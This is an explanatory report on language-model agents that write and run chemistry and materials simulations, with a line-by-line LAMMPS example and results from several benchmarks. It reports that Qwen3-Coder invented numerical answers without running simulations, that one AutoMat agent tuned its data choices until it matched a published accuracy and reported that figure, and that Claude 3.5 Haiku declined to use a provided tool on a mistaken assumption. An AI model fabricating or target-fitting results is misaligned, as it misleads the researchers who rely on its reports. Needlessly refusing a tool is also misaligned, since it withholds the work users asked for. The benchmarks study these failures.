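# Language-model agents that run chemistry simulations and laboratories, and how to use them safely

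## Input files, simulation programs and the agents that drive them

Computational chemists run simulation programs to calculate how molecules and materials behave, such as how much a metal expands when it warms, how fast a reaction goes, or how tightly a drug molecule binds to a protein. Each program reads an input file, a text that specifies the system to compute, the method and the settings. For decades, people with years of training wrote these files. Since 2023, researchers have connected large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to these programs and in some cases to laboratory robots. The models now write input files, start the calculations, read the results and choose what to run next.

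### What the programs compute

Molecular dynamics (MD) simulates the motion of atoms in small time steps. The program starts with a position and a velocity for every atom and calculates the force on each from an interatomic potential, a formula or trained model that assigns an energy to any arrangement of the atoms. The force on an atom points in the direction that lowers this energy fastest, and its size is the slope of the energy in that direction. After a step of length Δt, an atom of mass m at position r, with velocity v and force F, is at about r + vΔt + (F/2m)Δt². The program then recomputes the forces and repeats the process. The step has to be much shorter than the time an atom takes to vibrate, so it is usually about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and half a million steps cover half a billionth of a second. Averages over such a run give the density, the pressure or the rate of diffusion.

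Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the forces on atoms by solving for the electrons, rather than using a ready-made formula. An exact quantum-mechanical treatment needs a function of the coordinates of all the electrons, which is impractical for more than a few of them. DFT works with the electron density, a function of only three coordinates. The program starts with a guessed density, solves for the electrons' states in the field that density produces, calculates a new density from those states, and repeats until the old and new densities agree. Nobody has a usable exact expression for one term in the energy, the exchange-correlation term, so the user must choose among approximations. DFT usually handles hundreds of atoms, while MD handles millions. Researchers often fit interatomic potentials to DFT results.

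Different research groups wrote these programs over several decades, and each program has its own commands, defaults and file layout. Quantum ESPRESSO and VASP both do DFT, but the energy cutoff, which controls the fineness of the calculation, is in rydbergs in Quantum ESPRESSO and in electronvolts in VASP. One rydberg is about 13.6 electronvolts. LAMMPS and NAMD both do MD, but an input file for one does not work in the other. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, explain why both people and models make mistakes in such languages. The order of the commands can matter, an omitted setting takes a default value without notice, and these languages lack the compilers and checkers that catch mistakes in a language like Python before anything runs. Researchers also seldom publish their input files, so language models have had few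 examples to learn from.

### A crystal of aluminium, line by line

LAMMPS, the Large-scale Atomic/Molecular Massively Parallel Simulator, is one of the most widely used MD programs. Verduzco, Holbrook and Strachan (2023), in *GPT-4 as an interface between researchers and computational software*, had GPT-4 write LAMMPS files for a small task, which the same group gave to newer models three years later. The task is to equilibrate an aluminium crystal, that is, to run it until its temperature, pressure and volume settle around steady values. The crystal measures five unit cells each way, the conditions are 300 kelvin and one atmosphere, and the run lasts 500 picoseconds (a picosecond is a thousand femtoseconds). Thirteen lines are enough:

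```
units         metal
boundary      p p p
lattice       fcc 4.05
region        cell block 0 5 0 5 0 5
create_box    1 cell
create_atoms  1 box
pair_style    eam/alloy
pair_coeff    * * Al_EA.eam.alloy Al
velocity      all create 300.0 48271
timestep      0.001
fix           hold all npt temp 300.0 300.0 0.1 iso 1.01325 1.01325 1.0
thermo        1000
run           500000
```

A mistake in an input file can cause a loud error, such as a crash or an obviously impossible result, or a silent error, in which the run finishes with a plausible but wrong result. According to the LAMMPS manual page *Common issues that are often regarded as bugs*, the program detects most errors while reading commands and some only midway through the run. It has no general way to detect a number that is legal but wrong.

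The first line sets the units for the rest of the file. LAMMPS's *units command* lists the units for `metal` as ångströms (10⁻¹⁰ metres) for distance, picoseconds for time, electronvolts for energy and bars for pressure. Under `real`, another common choice, times are in femtoseconds. Changing `metal` to `real` would shorten the run from 500 picoseconds to half a picosecond, and it could still finish without an error, leaving a crystal that had barely begun to settle. The energies in the potential file are also in electronvolts. A program that read them as kilocalories per mole, the `real` unit, would make every force 23 times too weak unless it detected the mismatch. If the units line is missing, LAMMPS defaults to `lj`, a system without physical units in which the number after `fcc` is a density, not a length. The atoms would then start at about a quarter of their proper spacing.

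`boundary p p p` makes the box periodic in all three directions, so an atom that leaves on one side comes back in on the other, and a small block behaves like a piece of an endless crystal. This is the LAMMPS default, so leaving the line out changes nothing. `s s s` would leave every face open, and the simulation would describe a speck of metal two nanometres wide with roughly half its atoms at the surface. With this file, LAMMPS would stop with an error, because it does not allow pressure control along a direction that is not periodic.

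The next four lines build the crystal. As LAMMPS's *lattice command* explains, `fcc` (face-centred cubic) stands for a cubic cell with four atoms, and 4.05 is the length of its edge, the lattice constant. Five cells in each direction make 500 atoms. Some of the models that Holbrook and colleagues tested set the lattice constant to 1 ångström, a generic placeholder, which would make aluminium 66 times too dense. A small error, such as 4.10, would be corrected in this file, because the pressure control lets the box shrink to its natural size. In a run at fixed volume, the same error would keep the crystal stretched throughout without causing a crash. In 2023, the mistakes in GPT-4's files for this task and a similar one with nickel came mainly from a redundant `replicate` line. Here, `replicate 5 5 5` would multiply the already complete crystal by 125, giving 62,500 atoms. The density would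 still be right, but the run would take over a hundred times as much computation.

The two `pair` lines choose the interatomic potential, here one of the embedded-atom type (EAM) that is common for metals. LAMMPS's *pair_style eam command* gives the energy of atom i, which for a single element is

E_i = F(Σ_j ρ(r_ij)) + ½ Σ_j φ(r_ij),

where r_ij is the distance to neighbour j. The first term is the energy of placing the atom in the electron density ρ that its neighbours supply, and the second adds up a pairwise interaction φ. Tables for F, ρ and φ sit in the file `Al_EA.eam.alloy`, together with the distance beyond which atoms no longer interact. `eam` and `eam/alloy` use the same formula with different file formats, and confusing them was the commonest error on the aluminium task in Holbrook and colleagues' tests. That one is usually loud, since the program cannot make sense of the table.

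A wrong file in the right format is worse than a missing one, because the simulation can still run. Verduzco and colleagues noticed that some of GPT-4's inputs named `Al99.eam.alloy`, a real aluminium potential by Mishin and Farkas, although the task called for the one by Ercolessi and Adams. GPT-4 added a warning that the user must supply the correct file. But if both files were in the folder and nobody read the warning, the simulation would run without an error, using a different model of aluminium from the one requested.

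`velocity` gives the atoms random starting speeds for 300 kelvin (the second number only seeds the random generator). The atoms begin exactly at their resting positions, so about half of this motion soon turns into potential energy, and the temperature falls towards 150 kelvin until the temperature control brings it back. Some practitioners therefore start at double the target, so a number that differs from the request is not always an error. In one of Holbrook and colleagues' runs, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 600 kelvin, and the expert who reviewed the script passed it.

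The simulated time is the time step multiplied by the number of steps, so 500,000 steps of 0.001 picoseconds make 500 picoseconds. A user thinking in femtoseconds might write `timestep 1` and set a step of one picosecond by mistake. At 300 kelvin, an aluminium atom would then move about five ångströms in a single step, past its nearest neighbours, and the forces would become enormous. This error is easy to notice, because atoms that move too fast within one step can go missing, as the LAMMPS documentation describes. Writing `timestep 0.0001` is a harder mistake to notice, because the run stays stable but covers only a tenth of the intended time.

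`fix` holds the temperature and pressure. The three numbers after `temp` are the starting temperature, the final temperature and a damping time, which sets how quickly the control pulls the system back towards its target. The three numbers after `iso` do the same for pressure. LAMMPS's *fix nvt command* recommends damping times of around 100 time steps for temperature and 1,000 for pressure, which here means 0.1 and 1 picosecond. With much smaller values the temperature and volume fluctuate wildly, and with much larger ones they take very long to settle. The examples on the same page use 100.0 and 1000.0, which are suitable when time is measured in femtoseconds. In a `metal` file they mean 100 and 1,000 picoseconds, so the pressure damping time would be twice the length of the whole run.

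Pressure units can cause a similar error. When the input is in bar, one atmosphere is 1.01325, and entering 1 instead makes no measurable difference for a solid. Entering 101325, the same pressure in pascals, would compress the crystal at about 100,000 atmospheres. The simulation would still equilibrate, but at the wrong pressure.

The last command, `thermo`, prints temperature, pressure and energy every thousand steps. It has no effect on the physics, but without it nobody can see whether the crystal settled. Interpreting its output also takes some knowledge. In a system of N atoms, the momentary temperature T fluctuates by about T√(2/(3N)), so with 500 atoms at 300 kelvin, a swing of 11 kelvin either way is normal.

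### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 wrote the files and people ran them. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as writing files and running programs, and use the results to choose its next action. To do this, it needs a harness, which is the software and instructions that give the model tools, memory and a way to act. The model produces a request, such as to run an input file. The harness carries out the request and adds the program's output to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another request or a final answer.

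*ChemGraph* (Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli, 2025) describes a small system of this kind from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. When a user asks for the enthalpy of a reaction (the heat it takes up or gives off), the model calls three tools for each substance. The first turns the name into a SMILES string (a one-line text code for a molecule), the second turns the string into three-dimensional coordinates, and the third runs the simulation. A reaction with three or four substances therefore takes nine to twelve calls. The model chooses which tool to call at each step, and it can choose badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the models tested, sometimes skipped the first tool and wrote the SMILES string from memory, or declined to use the tool because it assumed that a systematic chemical name would not work.

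ChemGraph's tools are functions that a programmer wrote in advance. *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (Dral, Nawaz and Ullah, 2026), a survey of agents for atomistic simulation, lists this as one of four ways for agents to use chemistry software. In the aluminium example, such a function might let the model choose only the metal, temperature and duration, and set everything else itself, including the units and damping times. This makes most of the errors described above impossible, but it also prevents the model from running any calculation that the programmer did not foresee.

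A second route is a tool server, a separate program whose functions agents call through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. This lets one group maintain a chemistry tool while another builds the agent. A third route is for the agent to write its own code during the run, including the input files. It can then use every feature of the simulation program, but it can also make a mistake in any of the thirteen lines. The remaining route is a library of written procedures, usually called skills, that the agent consults as needed. A skill might explain how to choose a damping time for a metal. Skills guide what the agent writes but don't constrain it, though many also include prepared functions.

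A system can combine several of these routes, and newer systems tend to give the agent more freedom. In Dral and colleagues' list, two of the 21 systems from 2024 and 2025 run code that the agent wrote itself, compared with 16 of the 40 from 2026. The number that use retrieved procedures rose from one to twelve. Most systems that use these newer routes also use prepared functions.

### How the field has grown

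The first well-known chemistry agents were built more for laboratory work than for simulation. Coscientist, which Daniil Boiko and colleagues published in 2023, designed and carried out laboratory procedures. ChemCrow, which Andres Bran and colleagues published in 2024, gave a language model chemistry tools it could use to plan the synthesis of a molecule. Agents for simulation appeared at about the same time, and many more followed.

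Dral and colleagues found 61 of these systems up to 8 August 2026 and sorted them by the largest unit of work each one demonstrates. The smallest unit is a single calculation, such as finding a molecule's lowest-energy shape. In an *in silico* experiment, the agent plans a series of calculations, runs them and analyses the results. For a paper, the agent goes from a question to a written manuscript.

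| First public appearance | Systems | One calculation | *In silico* experiment | Paper | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026, to 8 August | 40 | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 27 | 29 | 4 | 1 |

The scale has two more levels. In a campaign, a series of connected studies leads to several papers, and in an agenda, the system decides by itself what to investigate. No surveyed system reaches either level, but ChemMate, from July 2026, comes closest. It took five separate studies from an idea to a written result, two of them as far as a draft manuscript, while a person approved the key steps.

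The growth is real, but the individual numbers are uncertain. Dral and colleagues read papers and did not run the systems, so the table records what developers showed, not how well it works. Their list grew from 37 to 61 systems during the writing, mostly through existing papers that the first searches had missed, so 61 is a minimum. Classifying a few systems differently could reverse the overall lead of experiments over single calculations, 29 to 27, but not the lead among the 2026 systems. Two of the 61 systems are their own, and Dral holds equity in the company that develops one of them, Protomia. Protomia is also one of the four systems at the level of a paper, and it has no formal publication or systematic evaluation yet.

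Most systems generate structures, fewer run molecular dynamics or electronic-structure calculations, and only a minority attempt to calculate reaction barriers. These barriers determine how fast a reaction goes and are among the harder quantities to compute.

Dral and colleagues also see specialised chemistry agents disappearing as a separate product. General-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can now do much of the same work, and chemists increasingly write skills for them instead of building a system from scratch. It is an open question whether the added chemistry helps. They recommend matched trials against a coding agent with no chemistry skills, and note that specialisation might hurt by steering the agent towards a workflow that does not suit the task.

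### What users hope to gain

The most modest claim about agents is that they take over routine work. Verduzco and colleagues already made this claim for GPT-4. Its input files for simple tasks often ran unchanged, and its files for harder tasks gave researchers a draft to correct. They also found that GPT-4 could describe an existing input file in plain English, either step by step or briefly enough for a paper's methods section. This might help with an old problem, which is that published descriptions of simulations often leave out settings that another group would need to repeat the work.

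Pham and colleagues argue that an agent makes computational chemistry more accessible because the user can ask for a calculation in ordinary language. Dral and colleagues report that new students in their course use the group's agent by default for any calculation. But someone who could not have written the aluminium file is also unlikely to notice a problem such as a damping time of 100 picoseconds in it.

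An agent can work through the night, restart failed jobs and hand parts of the work to copies of itself, so one researcher can get through many more calculations. Dral and colleagues expect this to make computing power scarcer. Agents also often retry failed calculations with other settings, and the language model adds its own cost. Most of the papers they surveyed report neither the cost of the calculations nor that of the language model. Running more calculations also produces more results that no person has read, and agents become less reliable as the delegated task grows.

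Anyone who runs such an agent or relies on its results therefore has to ask whether the input is right and who checks it. They also have to ask who might misuse the agent, because anyone who can type a request can use its skills.

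## Deciding how much of a study to hand to an agent

A user can ask an agent to choose one setting, write a whole input file, or answer the scientific question behind the simulation. The survey by Dral and colleagues records the largest task that developers have shown each agent doing, but a user deciding what to delegate also needs to know how often an agent succeeds. The success rate depends on the size of the task, how much of the method the user specifies, and the language model.

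### From a single calculation to an open question

*Aitomia* (Hu, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs quantum-chemical calculations on request. A later revision of the paper reports tests of the agent's January and February 2026 versions on 47 tasks at three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the request names the calculation and the method, such as optimising the geometry of p-xylene with the AIQM1 method. At the middle level, the request gives hints, such as asking the agent to find the more stable of two forms of acetaldehyde by comparing their thermodynamic properties and infrared spectra. At the highest level, the request is an ordinary chemical question, such as how an added amino group changes the ultraviolet absorption of benzene.

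The researchers ran every task ten times. They counted a run as a success if its numbers matched a manual calculation almost exactly and its written analysis contained no serious chemical mistake. Aitomia succeeded in 99.6% of runs on the 27 lowest-level tasks, failing once in 270 runs. It succeeded in 70.9% of runs on the 11 middle-level tasks and 45.6% on the nine open questions.

Many of the failures began when the agent did not check an intermediate result. A geometry optimisation should end at an energy minimum. An imaginary vibrational frequency in the next calculation shows that it did not, but Aitomia still calculated thermodynamic properties from the wrong structure. Its final report often named the problem correctly, but by then it had already calculated the wrong values. In another task, the agent had to compare two shapes of salicylic acid, one with an internal hydrogen bond and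 one without. It looked the molecule up by name, which returns only one shape, so it could end up comparing that structure with itself.

The fall from 99.6 to 45.6% has more than one cause. The open questions were vaguer than the simple requests and took more steps. The developers had also used the simple tasks and some of the middle ones while building the system, but none of the open questions. Dral is an author of both the survey and Aitomia, so here too the developers were testing their own system.

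### Length and guidance tested separately

Zhang, Felix and colleagues (2026), in *CompMat-Bench*, varied task length and guidance independently. They started from 15 peer-reviewed studies in computational materials science, 14 of them published between January and March 2026. They excluded studies that were public before August 2025, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data. They divided each study into steps, reproduced a connected set of them on their own computers, and turned these into 94 tasks. In 30 tasks, the agent writes the input files for a computationally demanding simulation but does not run it. In 29, it analyses outputs that the researchers had already computed. In the other 35, it runs a less demanding calculation and analyses the result.

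A program grades the answers by fixed rules, without a language model as judge. It compares the agent's settings and numbers with those from the researchers' own reproduction. It accepts a range of values where several are sound, and treats physically equivalent answers as equal. Computed quantities usually have to be within 10% of the reproduced value. A typical task has 12 such checks, and the agent passes the task only if it meets all of them.

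To vary the guidance, the researchers wrote a second version of the request for 52 tasks, without advice on the method. One of these tasks concerns magnons, which are waves that run through the magnetic moments of a crystal, in this case chromium nitride. The full request names the two mathematical steps for calculating the waves' energies from the magnetic couplings. With the reduced request, the agent gets the same data and has to find the same energies, but must work out the method itself.

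To vary the length of the work, the researchers joined tasks from the same study into eight workflows of three or four stages. The agent runs every calculation itself and has five hours on a machine with 128 processor cores. Seven models each attempted every workflow three times with full guidance and three times with reduced guidance, or 24 runs per model at each level of guidance.

| Pass rate by model | All 94 single tasks, full guidance | The 52 tasks with two versions, full guidance | The same 52 tasks, reduced guidance | Workflows, full guidance | Workflows, reduced guidance |
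|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 96% | not run | not run | not run |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 96% | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 88% | 88% | 92% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 90% | 83% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 68% | 62% | 60% | 54% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 66% | 65% | 60% | 67% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66% | 63% | 54% | 42% | 50% |
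| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63% | 60% | not run | not run | not run |

On single tasks with full guidance, pass rates range from 62.8 to 97.9%. The lowest rate is a poor measure of ability because Gemini 4 Carbon did not finish 34 of the tasks within the one-hour limit. With two and a half hours for those tasks, it passed 86 in total, up from 59. An agent's time limit can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

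The strongest models tested on workflows did little worse when the task was longer or the guidance was reduced, but failed more often when both changed. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon passed all 24 workflow runs with full guidance. On single tasks, reducing the guidance led to one fewer pass for GPT-6.1 Sol and no change for Gemini 4 Argon. On workflows with reduced guidance, each failed three of 24 runs. The effect was larger for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose pass rate fell by 7 percentage points with reduced guidance, 11 with the longer task, and 36 with both. An agent can usually devise the method for one step. When it has to devise and carry out a chain of steps, it has more chances to choose badly, and each choice affects the rest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model, lost 21 points on workflows even with full guidance, often because it ran out of time.

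The harness made little difference here. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 85 tasks in the researchers' own harness, MatClaw, and 86 in OpenAI's Codex. Results on single tasks also predicted results on workflows well. With full guidance, the seven models ranked in nearly the same order on both (rank correlation 0.93), and the single tasks took only about 2% of the computing time. A group comparing models for a long study can therefore learn a good deal from short tasks in its own field.

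### Why input files were the hardest part

The main comparison covers four agents: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-5.6 Sol in two harnesses. All four did worst at preparing inputs, where DeepSeek passed 37% of tasks, Gemini 70%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 77% in either harness. On the other two kinds of task, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol passed between 97% and 100%.

The main reason is a lack of feedback. An agent that runs a program sees an error message when a line is wrong and can correct it, but in the input tasks the agent hands in files that have not been run. All 18 software usage mistakes that Zhang and colleagues found on single tasks were in input tasks. The three models whose failures they analysed in detail made none in the workflows, where they ran everything themselves. Input tasks are also harder to pass because one missed check fails a task, and they have about 17 checks on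 average, compared with about 11 for the others, according to the paper's task list. A failed file may therefore need only one correction, though someone still has to find the error.

Some of the knowledge is also missing from the manuals. One task asks for LAMMPS files for a layer of tungsten disulphide on a layer of tungsten diselenide, with six types of atom. The line that sets the force between the layers must give an element name for each type. The manual's example has two types, and all four agents copied its form and gave only two names. The researchers then repeated the task five times with each of the three models, and all 15 attempts contained the same mistake. All four agents also left out the correction for van der Waals attraction in a DFT calculation of the same two layers. Several models may therefore agree on an input file because they share a gap in their knowledge.

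Repeating a run helps weak models more than strong ones. In a test of 20 tasks with five attempts each, DeepSeek passed some attempts and failed others on 11 tasks, so another attempt often changed the outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on only two tasks. On each of the other 18, its five attempts either all passed or all failed.

Newer models seem to have narrowed this gap. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon failed nine fully guided single tasks between them. Three of the failures were wrong choices of physics and six were format errors or broken rules, such as a missing field in the answer. None was a mistake in using the software.

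### Warnings that the agents ignored

An agent can repair a workflow crash because it sees the error message, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that produce no message. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol failed a total of 50 workflow runs, 38 of them because of scientific errors. The agent made a wrong physical choice in 16 of these and implemented a correct choice wrongly, for example with a sign error, in the other 22. DeepSeek reached the time limit in 11 of the 12 remaining failures. The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon failed six runs, all because of scientific errors.

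The chromium nitride workflow shows how such an error passes unnoticed. After the DFT calculation, a program called Wannier90 constructs compact orbitals around the atoms and prints their spread, a measure of how compact they are. The next stage calculates the magnetic couplings from these orbitals. In the successful runs, the spread was 25 to 28 square ångströms. In nine of the 15 failed runs, either the spread was 105 to 215 square ångströms or the procedure had not converged, and the couplings were off by as much as 116%. In all nine, the warning was in the agent's own output, but the agent went on to the next stage without changing the settings.

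An experienced researcher would have stopped there. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people learn what a normal spread looks like through practice and rarely write it down, so models have had little chance to learn it. That explanation is a guess, but the behaviour matches Aitomia's with imaginary frequencies. In both cases, a person could have seen evidence of the error before the final result.

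### Why another test found a success rate of 21%

*MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, May 2026) came to a much bleaker conclusion. It tested agents on 169 molecular dynamics problems for LAMMPS and GROMACS, a program used mainly for biological molecules. Easy problems ask for a quantity such as the average temperature or energy, medium ones need more analysis of the output, and hard ones need a special kind of simulation, such as stretching a material to find its stiffness. The best agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, each solved 21% of the easy problems and 4% of the hard ones. Claude Code solved 7% of the medium problems and Codex solved 4%.

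Vague requests do not seem to explain this, since the paper's printed example, a simulation of polyethylene, specifies the potential, its cutoff, the time step and the number of steps. However, the models used, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are several generations behind the leading models in CompMat-Bench. Syntax errors made up 50% and 37% of the errors in their failed runs, respectively.

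The time limit was also strict. An agent had five minutes plus three times the duration of the reference simulation to write the files, run them, correct mistakes and analyse the output. Claude Code and Codex started a simulation in 84% and 98% of the easy problems, respectively, but delivered an answer in only 33% and 37%, so most of their failures on easy problems were missing answers. The answers they did deliver were right about three times in five on easy problems and about once in six on hard ones. Wrong answers are more worrying for a user than missing ones because they may go unnoticed.

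Grading was also strict, since every requested quantity had to fall within 5% of the reference value, while CompMat-Bench usually allows 10%. Every problem required a full simulation, whereas most CompMat-Bench tasks cover a single step. Full simulations are no longer a barrier in themselves, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon completed every fully guided workflow, but they had five hours for each one. No model took both tests, so the effect of newer models cannot be separated from the effect of easier conditions.

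Qwen3-Coder, an open model and one of the weaker agents, also invented results, which a user could not detect from the final number alone. It gave answers to 58% of the easy problems but had started a simulation for only 23%, and fabricated answers made up 46% of the errors in its failed runs. Kumar and colleagues checked for fabricated answers by hand and counted them as failures.

Kumar and colleagues also report a score of 91.6% for human experts, which is not directly comparable with the agents' 21%. To check the dataset, five experts simulated ten systems each, and 87 of their 95 quantities came within 5% of the reference. The experts' score counts quantities, while the agents' score counts whole problems. The experts had about two quantities per system, so if their errors were independent, they would have solved about 85% of whole problems. That is still far above 21%, but Kumar and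 colleagues do not say whether the experts worked under the agents' time limit, and they list the lack of a human baseline among the study's limitations. The experts' eight misses also show that a value more than 5% from the reference does not always mean incompetent work.

### Reproducing a published claim

Asking an agent to reproduce a published result comes closer to handing over a study. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AutoMat from 85 claims in ten papers. An agent receives a claim, the paper it comes from and, in many cases, files from the original authors. It has up to 72 hours to produce evidence for or against the claim. A second language model then scores the attempt against a procedure written by experts, and a score of at least four out of five counts as success.

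The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 53% of the claims, and the weakest, Codex with GPT-5.4, on 23%. When agents had the original code, trained models or data, success rates ranged from 37 to 71%. When they had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper's text, success rates were close to zero for every agent except the one with Opus 4.6. A published paper leaves out settings, so it gives an agent less guidance than it appears to.

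Huang and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 the papers and files without letting it run anything. The judge rated its understanding of the claims at 4.88 out of 5 and its choice of parameters at 3.83. For 28 of the 85 claims, it understood the aim well but did not specify a method that would reproduce the result. A fluent summary of a study is therefore poor evidence that an agent can carry it out.

In another group of AutoMat claims, the simulations were finished and the agent only had to decide whether the outputs supported the claim. Success rates were 36 to 45%, while most agents in CompMat-Bench's main comparison passed nearly all the analysis tasks. Newer models may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differ, because CompMat-Bench specifies which quantity to extract, while AutoMat requires the agent to interpret the outputs.

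An agent that is given the expected answer can adjust its procedure until it gets that answer, so a user who wants an independent check should withhold the target value. In one run, an agent tried to reproduce a published claim that a trained model predicts the phases of certain alloys with an accuracy of about 0.89 within a given temperature range. The agent had not identified which of the 35 columns in the data held the temperature. It tried several ranges of values, picked a column and a range that gave nearly the published accuracy, and reported 0.8894. The column was the wrong one, but the judge still rated the claim as mostly reproduced.

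The judge is a weakness of this benchmark, though it did not inflate the agents' scores overall. On 40 runs, it gave the same score as an expert in 78% of cases and was usually stricter when they differed. Many of the claims also come from a few sources. Zhang and colleagues found that at least 31 of the 85 came from a single paper.

| Test | Work given to the agent | Strongest models or system tested | Time limit | Condition for success | Best result |
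|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aitomia, Hu and colleagues | 47 chemistry requests, from precise to open | Aitomia, early 2026 | not stated | match with a manual calculation and sound analysis | 99.6, 70.9 and 45.6% at rising autonomy |
| MDGYM, Kumar and colleagues | 169 full MD simulations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2-Codex | 5 minutes plus three reference runs | every quantity within 5% | 21% easy, 7% medium, 4% hard |
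| AutoMat, Huang and colleagues | 85 published claims | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 72 hours | at least 4 of 5 from a language-model judge | 53% |
| CompMat-Bench, single tasks, Zhang and colleagues | 94 research steps with full guidance | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 hour | every fixed check | 97.9% |
| CompMat-Bench, workflows, Zhang and colleagues | 8 chains of steps with reduced guidance | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon | 5 hours | every fixed check on the final result | 87.5% |

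The rows differ in task, model, time and grading, so the rise from 21 to 97.9% does not measure how much models have improved. Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and they all show that success falls when the agent has to work out more of the procedure itself.

### Calculating and running a study

The best current models are extremely good at well-defined calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, four of them on electronic structure. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with web access, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under three dollars. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five agents solved 21. The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked, they found that the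 errors were in their own solutions.

These problems apply known techniques to a new case, and each has a single answer that a program can check. Chandra and colleagues point out that a research project reaches such a problem only late. Before that, someone has to choose a question worth asking and turn it into something that can be calculated. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. In their experience, current agents are poor at making this kind of change, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues did not measure either tendency.

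Astra missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. None of the other agents solved it either. The problem's wording is slightly imprecise, as real data often are, so the failure may be relevant to real studies.

A correct final answer may also hide flawed reasoning. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded derivations of published results in theoretical physics part by part. Five models got between 49 and 68% of the problems completely right, and even with tools they made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument. The 49 out of 50 result therefore applies to problems with a checkable final answer, and a user who also needs the derivation should expect a lower success rate.

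### A rule for delegating

The evidence supports handing over a piece of work in one go if you can state the method, the agent can run the program it writes for, and you can check the result without relying on the agent's account. If any of these conditions is missing, the evidence supports handing over less.

The aluminium crystal simulation from the previous section meets all three. The user can specify the potential, temperature, pressure and duration in the request, LAMMPS runs the file quickly, and anyone can compare the density with a published value. A strong current model should complete this kind of task nearly every time.

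Often the user knows the question but not the method. The agent can then propose a method in writing, including the potential, system size and run length, and the user can settle these choices before anything runs. This turns a request with reduced guidance into one with full guidance, the condition in which GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon failed none of their workflows. If the agent cannot run the program, perhaps because of a licence or the need for a supercomputer, the input files it writes are drafts that still need testing.

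A longer study is best divided where one stage passes a result to the next, because the imaginary frequencies and the oversized orbitals were visible at those points. The user should decide in advance what range of values is normal and have the agent stop if a result falls outside it.

A person should choose the question and make the final interpretation. Dral and colleagues suggest judging an agent's work on three points: whether the procedure was valid, whether the computation ran correctly, and whether the conclusions follow from what the agent computed. They consider agents fairly robust at single calculations but say that larger studies still need substantial supervision. The tests above support this, though they provide much less evidence on the third point than on the first two.

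The rule is untested because no person approved a plan or inspected an intermediate result in any of these experiments. Its benefit is an inference from where the agents failed. One reason for caution is that Huang and colleagues' agent, which had a separate planning phase, did not reproduce more claims than ordinary Claude Code on the same model. But no person reviewed that agent's plans, so the comparison shows only that planning by the agent alone was not enough.

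The evidence on long workflows with reduced guidance is also limited. A score of 21 out of 24 is compatible with a true success rate of about 70 to 96%, and the uncertainty is larger still because the 24 runs repeat only eight workflows. The drop from 24 to 21 could be chance for one model, but chance is less likely because two models show the same drop. CompMat-Bench did not test any Claude model, and it did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on single tasks, on the workflows.

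All the tasks in CompMat-Bench and AutoMat come from studies that had already worked. Researchers selected these studies because their results were known and reproducible, and CompMat-Bench also leaves out studies that propose new ideas. A real project may rely on a method that cannot answer its question, and these tests do not show whether an agent would notice.

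## Writing the request and the input file

A request in ordinary language almost never specifies every line of the input file. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) argue that these gaps are a deeper problem than code that fails to run. Two agents can fill the gaps differently and each produce a simulation that runs to the end and obeys the laws of physics. The agents will have simulated different things, and neither output will show which one the user meant.

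### One reservoir, three descriptions

Lie and colleagues built an agent called JutulGPT, in which GPT-5.2 writes scripts for JutulDarcy, a program that simulates fluid flow through porous rock. They asked it for a model in which water pushes oil out of a dome-shaped reservoir with three layers of rock. The request specified the grid (300,000 cells), the average permeability of each layer (how easily fluid passes through it), four injection wells in the corners and three production wells somewhere inside. The injection wells had to inject one pore volume of water, enough to fill the empty space in the rock, over ten years. They also told the agent to ask about important decisions and to state its assumptions.

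The agent asked about the porosity, the viscosities and densities of the fluids, the starting conditions, the details of the wells and the height of the dome, and it proposed a value for each with a short reason. After several rounds of error messages and corrections, the simulation completed the full ten-year period.

The researchers then had the agent describe the finished model in three texts: detailed instructions for reproducing it, a technical report with equations, and a journal-style paragraph. They gave each text to a new agent that could not see the original code. All three agents produced a model that ran and gave plausible flow. Completing a run is a stricter test than not crashing, because JutulDarcy finishes only if mass-balance errors stay below a set tolerance, but none of the three models matched the original.

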